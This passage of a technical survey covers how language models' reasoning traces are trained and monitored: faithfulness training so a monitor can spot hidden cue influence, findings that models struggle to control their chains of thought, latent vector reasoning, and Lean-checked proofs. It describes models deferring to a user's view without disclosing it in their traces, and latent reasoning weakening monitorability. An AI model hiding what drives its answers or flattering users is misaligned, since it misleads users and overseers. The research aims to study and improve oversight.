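Here $R$ is a weight that depends on how much the trace helped or misled the second model. The formula omits a small constant for numerical stability. The same pairs could train a model with DPO. Unlike the DPO loss, this one has a separate term for the preferred trace, which counters likelihood displacement.

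On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the share of answers influenced by a cue that a monitor could detect from gpt-oss-120b's traces rose from 12% to 87% after training. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model hadn't just learned to mention every cue. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and says she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model argued in its trace that the matter was minor, and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but in its trace it called the act inconsiderate and stated that its answer would follow the user's view.

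In the example, the model still defers to the user after training, but it now says so in its trace. Across the main experiments with cues, a monitor that saw only the answers did about as well after training as before, which confirms that the change was in the traces. Preference training can therefore improve faithfulness directly, at least for the kinds of influence it covers.

The main limit is that training helps much more with some changes to a prompt than with others. Hase and Potts score monitors by the geometric mean of how often they detect real influence and how often they correctly report none. For Qwen3-235B, this score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Gains were about 2 points for general changes to a question, such as asking about a different mineral, and training on cues did not carry over to these changes.

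Rewriting traces worked better than relying on reinforcement learning to find faithful ones. On cues the model hadn't trained on, gpt-oss-120b scored 81% with rewriting, while pure reinforcement learning levelled off at about 67% because a model can't learn from traces it rarely writes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning for explanations, with GRPO rewarding a model for mentioning the factors that changed its decision and no others.

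### Instructions about the trace, and developers' restraint

A simpler way to control a trace would be to tell the model how to reason. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works. Told to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome", Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presents the same work, overall compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. Compliance fell with more reinforcement learning, dropping by more than a factor of ten during training for one Olmo 3 model. These results show that training on outcomes can improve a model's answers while making its trace harder to direct. However, the instructions mostly concerned wording, so the results don't show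 whether a model would follow a request to plan first or check at the end.

OpenAI regards the low rates as good news, because they suggest that models can't easily hide their reasoning from a monitor. The company has also committed not to directly optimise the traces of its frontier reasoning models. Rewarding how a trace looks can change the text without changing the behaviour behind it.

The format of OpenAI's open models makes such a policy practical. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the models to reason in a chain of thought, which they write in a separate channel from the final answer. A developer can then judge only the answer. The trace still changes during training, but it is not rewarded for looking right.

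A developer with a policy like this gives up step-level labels, preferences between traces, and even the kind of training Hase and Potts propose, because all of them involve judging the trace itself. The Allen Institute, by contrast, trained Olmo 3 Think on preferences between whole traces.

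## Rewarding reasoning that is not ordinary text

Preference labels and rewards act on tokens because a training method needs the probability of whatever it rewards, and a language model gives each token a probability. But a model's reasoning doesn't have to be ordinary text. In latent reasoning, the intermediate steps are vectors, which have no probabilities. A model can also write its steps in a formal language, which still consists of tokens but lets a program check the steps and reject invalid ones.

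### Why a reward needs a probability

The policy gradient multiplies each token's coefficient by $\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, so every rewarded step must have a probability. Training also requires alternatives to compare. If a model writes "42" after "7 × 6 =" 80% of the time and "48" otherwise, repeated sampling will produce both, and the reward can show which worked better.

A hidden state is computed, not sampled:

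$$h_t = f(x, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1})$$

The same weights and prompt give the same vector every time, so there is no alternative to compare it with and no $\log \pi(h_t)$ to put into the formula.

Training can still change hidden states through the tokens they help produce, as it does the vectors in any language model, and DPO could compare two answers that follow the same latent steps. But the model has only one latent path to those answers, so training can't favour a better path over a worse one. A labeller couldn't help either, because nobody can read two lists of several thousand numbers and say which is the better step.

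### Coconut

Most current work on latent reasoning builds on Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Normally, the last hidden state is converted into probabilities for the next token, a program draws a token, and that token's vector is the next input. In Coconut's latent mode, the last hidden state itself is the next input. Hao and colleagues state that the next-token probability is not defined in this mode.

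The model learns latent mode in stages, starting from written solutions. In the pencil problem, the first stage would replace "7 × 12 = 84" with one or more vectors, and the model would still write "16 × 5 = 80, 84 − 80 = 4". Later stages replace more steps. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a vector has to help predict that text but doesn't have to summarise the step it replaced. This training uses no reward.

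These are the results for GPT-2, with accuracy in percent followed by the average number of tokens. ProntoQA and ProsQA are tests of logical deduction:

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 / 25.0 | 98.8 / 92.5 | 77.5 / 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1 / 8.2 | 99.8 / 9.0 | 97.0 / 14.2 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 / 8.2 | 52.4 / 9.0 | 76.1 / 14.2 |
| The stages without the vectors | 21.6 / 2.3 | 99.9 / 3.0 | 95.5 / 8.2 |

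Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by suggesting that one vector can hold several possible next steps, so the model can search them in parallel, while written reasoning commits to one. That may happen, but a model trained by gradually removing the written steps, with no vectors in their place, did nearly as well (last row), so parallel search can't account for much of the lead. The vectors matter more on GSM8K, where they added 12.5 points, but written reasoning still scored almost 9 points higher.

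### Getting round the missing probability

Three papers from 2026 apply reinforcement learning to models of this kind, and each deals with the missing probability differently.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Switch, a model that writes one ordinary token to enter latent mode and another to leave it, with Coconut-style vectors in between. GRPO can raise or lower the probabilities of these marker tokens along with those of the visible text, but the vectors add no term of their own to the update. The share of MATH-500 problems on which Switch used latent mode fell from 81% before reinforcement learning to 58% afterwards, so the training changed when the model reasons in vectors.

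In *Latent-GRPO* (2026), a latent step is a weighted average of word vectors. If the model gives "42" a probability of 0.8 and "48" a probability of 0.2, the next input is 0.8 times the vector for "42" plus 0.2 times the vector for "48". The method adds random noise to each word's score, which changes these weights, so the same text can lead to different mixtures. Each set of noisy scores has a probability density that GRPO can use.

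Ordinary GRPO made such models collapse, and the paper names three causes:

- Latent reasoning has to be learned through SFT first, and even then, noise can push the model into regions where it never finishes its response. *Latent-GRPO* leaves responses that reach the length limit out of the update.
- The noise is negative for about 37% of the words in a mixture, and the update then lowers a word's probability even if the answer was right. By the usual logic of policy gradients this isn't a mistake, since the successful mixture usually did contain less of that word than the model had predicted. But training collapsed without a version that keeps the noise positive. This version no longer gives a true probability, only a score that stands in for one.
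- Two good first steps can average into a bad one. A solution to the pencil problem can begin with 7 × 12 or with 16 × 5. A model that writes tokens picks one, but if training rewards both as mixtures, the first latent step may end up between them and lead to neither. *Latent-GRPO* therefore rewards the first step of only one correct attempt in each group.

You, Liu and colleagues keep the hidden states and invent a probability for them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off a random tenth of certain values inside the network on each pass. Several passes over the same text then give a cloud of slightly different vectors. The method, SLPO, fits a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ to four such passes, and scores the vector that the model actually used, which has $d$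 entries:

$$\log \tilde\pi(h_t) = -\frac{\lVert h_t - \mu_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2)$$

Training moves the mean towards the vectors on an attempt's path if the attempt reached the right answer, and away from them if it didn't. The variance needs a minimum value, because training could otherwise raise the score without limit by shrinking the variance towards zero. SLPO also learns when to stop, and it takes somewhat more steps on harder problems. You et al. prove that an update improves the expected reward if the step is small enough and the surrogate's gradient is close enough to the true one, but they don't measure how close it is.

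### Accuracy and length against written reasoning

The next table compares each method with written reasoning on the same base model. SLPO here starts from CODI, a latent model trained to match the hidden states of one that writes its steps. Length is the average number of visible tokens for Switch, and of reasoning steps or tokens for the others:

| Method, base model and tests | Latent: accuracy / length | Written: accuracy / length | Training of the written model |
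|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 79.3 / 1,721 | 80.6 / 2,079 | SFT |
| Switch, Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.2 / 1,608 | 88.6 / 1,819 | SFT |
| Latent-GRPO, Llama-3.2-1B, four easier tests | 58.3 / 21 | 58.0 / 94 | SFT and GRPO |
| Latent-GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four harder tests | 41.7 / 1,649 | 37.5 / 5,466 | SFT and GRPO |
| SLPO, Llama-3.2-1B, three grade-school tests | 55.0 / 5.8 | 56.3 / 24.5 | SFT |

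The *Latent-GRPO* comparison is the fairest of the three because only it trains both models with reinforcement learning. The latent model was slightly better on the easier tests and clearly better on the harder ones, with traces less than a third as long. The exceptions were SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, where written reasoning scored about 4 points higher, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where it scored 1.6 points higher.

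The Switch results make latent reasoning look better than they should, because the written model had only SFT. After SFT alone, Switch scored 66.7% on MATH-500, far below the written model's 80.6%. The 79.3% is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues describe it in one place as accuracy on the whole test and in another as accuracy on only the problems where the model used latent mode. They report 72.6% for the default run in an appendix. Switch also still writes more than 1,700 tokens per problem, so most of its reasoning is ordinary text.

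SLPO raised the average accuracy of its Llama model by only 0.4 points, from 54.6% to 55.0%. The share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose more, from 60.6% to 62.2%.

### Whether these methods control the intermediate states

*Latent-GRPO* and SLPO train the vectors themselves, but they give every vector on a path the same advantage, based on the final answer. GRPO does the same with the steps of a written solution, but the problem is harder to fix for vectors, because Step-DPO needs a judge who can find the first wrong step, and a judge can't find an error in a vector. *LaDi-RL* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to generate the latent steps, points out that the reward comes only after the model has turned those steps into text, so a wrong answer may be due to bad reasoning or to a bad rendering of good reasoning.

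Switch controls the vectors even less directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier SFT stages shape them more than the reward does, because no gradient passes through the latent positions during reinforcement learning. The reward can still change the vectors, because the network uses the same weights for them and for text, but nothing steers those changes towards better latent steps.

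It isn't clear that the content of Switch's vectors matters much, either. The researchers tested this on problems that the model had solved using latent mode. When they replaced each vector with zeros, accuracy fell from 100% to 33%. With random vectors of the same length it was still 90%, and with no latent steps it was 81%. They conclude that the latent step performs a specific computation, but a random vector contains no information about the problem, so the 90% result suggests the opposite for most of these problems. Zeros may do more damage simply because the network has never received such an input. The percentages are all multiples of 1/21, so there may have been only 21 problems, in which case the results for random vectors and no latent steps differ by two problems.

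Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, come closest to rewarding the intermediate states. They train a second language model to decode each latent step into an equation, then compute a coherence score, which is the share of decoded equations whose result appears on the left side of a later equation or in the answer. The full reward is

$$(1 + 0.1 \times \text{coherence}) \times \text{correct} + 0.5 \times \text{format}$$

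where "correct" and "format" are 1 or 0. An attempt with a right answer in the right format earns 1.6 if its steps are fully coherent and 1.5 if none of them connect. The difference looks small, but when every attempt in a group is right, only coherence separates them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies it.

The score measures one part of meaning (b), whether steps use earlier results, but not whether the steps are true. If the decoded steps for the pencil problem are 7 × 12 = 82, 16 × 5 = 78 and 82 − 78 = 4, coherence is perfect even though both products are wrong. The score is also computed from the decoder's equations, which may not describe what the vectors do in the network. Still, coherence was higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, and training on coherence and format without checking answers raised accuracy from 45.8% to 46.7%. The full reward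 gave 47.7% accuracy with an average of 8.4 tokens, compared with 54.3% and 25.4 tokens for written reasoning after SFT.

Step labels might not be useful even with a perfect decoder, because latent steps don't form a chain as written steps do. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed single steps in Coconut and CODI models and measured the effect on later steps. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step, but in the latent models the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the last. A label on one latent step would therefore give little information about the next step.

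### Proofs, programs and plans

A model that reasons in a formal language still produces tokens, so GRPO and DPO work without changes, and a program can enforce the language's rules on the reasoning steps.

Lean, for example, is a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every statement in a Lean proof follows from definitions, known theorems or earlier statements. The pencil solution that reaches 4 through 82 and 78 passes any check of its final answer, but it fails at the first line in Lean because no proof of `7 * 12 = 82` exists.

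Preference labels can't rule out a false step the way a proof checker can. If both solutions in a pair contain a false step, the labeller still has to choose one, and DPO then trains the model to favour it over the other. Preference training can make false steps rarer but can't eliminate them, because a language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. A checker can also be used after training, so a developer can discard every proof that fails.

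The errors a checker can reject depend on the language. An interpreter does the arithmetic in `7*12 - 16*5` correctly, but it also runs the mistaken `7*12 - 16 - 5` and returns 63. It catches programs that break the rules of the language, but only tests can catch valid programs that compute the wrong thing. Plans in a fixed grammar allow stricter checks, because each action lists what must be true before it and what changes afterwards. If "give a pupil 5 pencils" requires at least 5 pencils in stock, a plan to serve 17 pupils from a stock of 84 fails at the seventeenth action, when only 4 are left.

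DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) learned to write Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. To build its first training examples, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3, a general model, split each theorem into smaller claims and write them as a Lean outline with the proofs left blank. A smaller prover filled in the blanks, and Lean checked the result. The researchers then trained the main model with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the whole proof and 0 if it didn't.

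This is still a single verdict on a whole response, as in ordinary RLVR. But Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a proof can't earn the reward through two errors that cancel. The verdict doesn't show which step failed, so credit assignment is as hard as before. Early in training, the researchers also penalised proofs that omitted claims from the model's own outline. That rewards the organisation of the reasoning, which is meaning (a), and a program can check it.

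The 671-billion-parameter model proved 82.4% of the 244 problems in the test set of MiniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each problem, and 88.9% with 8,192. That many attempts would be of little use for written solutions, because nobody would know which one to trust, but Lean can check which proofs are valid. Formal proof was still harder for the model than finding answers. It proved 6 of 15 recent AIME problems, even though the theorem statements already contained the answers, while DeepSeek-V3 found the right answer to 8 by majority vote.

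### The unchecked translation

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means the same as the original problem. Suppose the school has 17 pupils and needs 85 pencils. A model might translate the number left over as `7 * 12 - 17 * 5`, using natural numbers. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean would accept a proof that no pencils are left over, even though the school is one short.

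Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, avoided this risk because people translated the problems by hand. If developers automate the translation, Lean can confirm that a statement is well formed, but a person or another language model must judge whether it means the same as the original problem. Preference training learns from the same kind of judgement, which has the same weaknesses here. Many questions, such as whether an apology sounds sincere, have no useful formal version.

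### What a reader can still follow

The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as directly observable and open to supervision at each step, while latent reasoning requires indirect methods such as probing. Adding formal languages gives this comparison:

| Form of the steps | What a person can follow | What a program can check |
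|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Every step, though the text may omit what influenced the answer | Usually only the final answer |
| Vectors | Nothing directly, though probes and decoders give partial readings | Only the final answer |
| Program | Every step, for readers who know the language | Whether it runs and passes tests |
| Formal proof | The statement and outline, for trained readers | Every step |

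Latent reasoning gives up readability for shorter traces. The loss of readability matters most to developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning, as OpenAI does. A written trace can be unfaithful, but a monitor can still look for gaps between it and the answer. When the reasoning is in vectors, the monitor depends on a decoder, which may misread them.

Formal proofs can also be hard to read. A long Lean proof may consist of calls to automatic procedures that confirm a claim without showing why it is true. But a reader can rely on the proof without following it, and only needs to read the statement, which is where any translation errors would be. Unfaithfulness also matters much less than it does for written reasoning, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the network found it.
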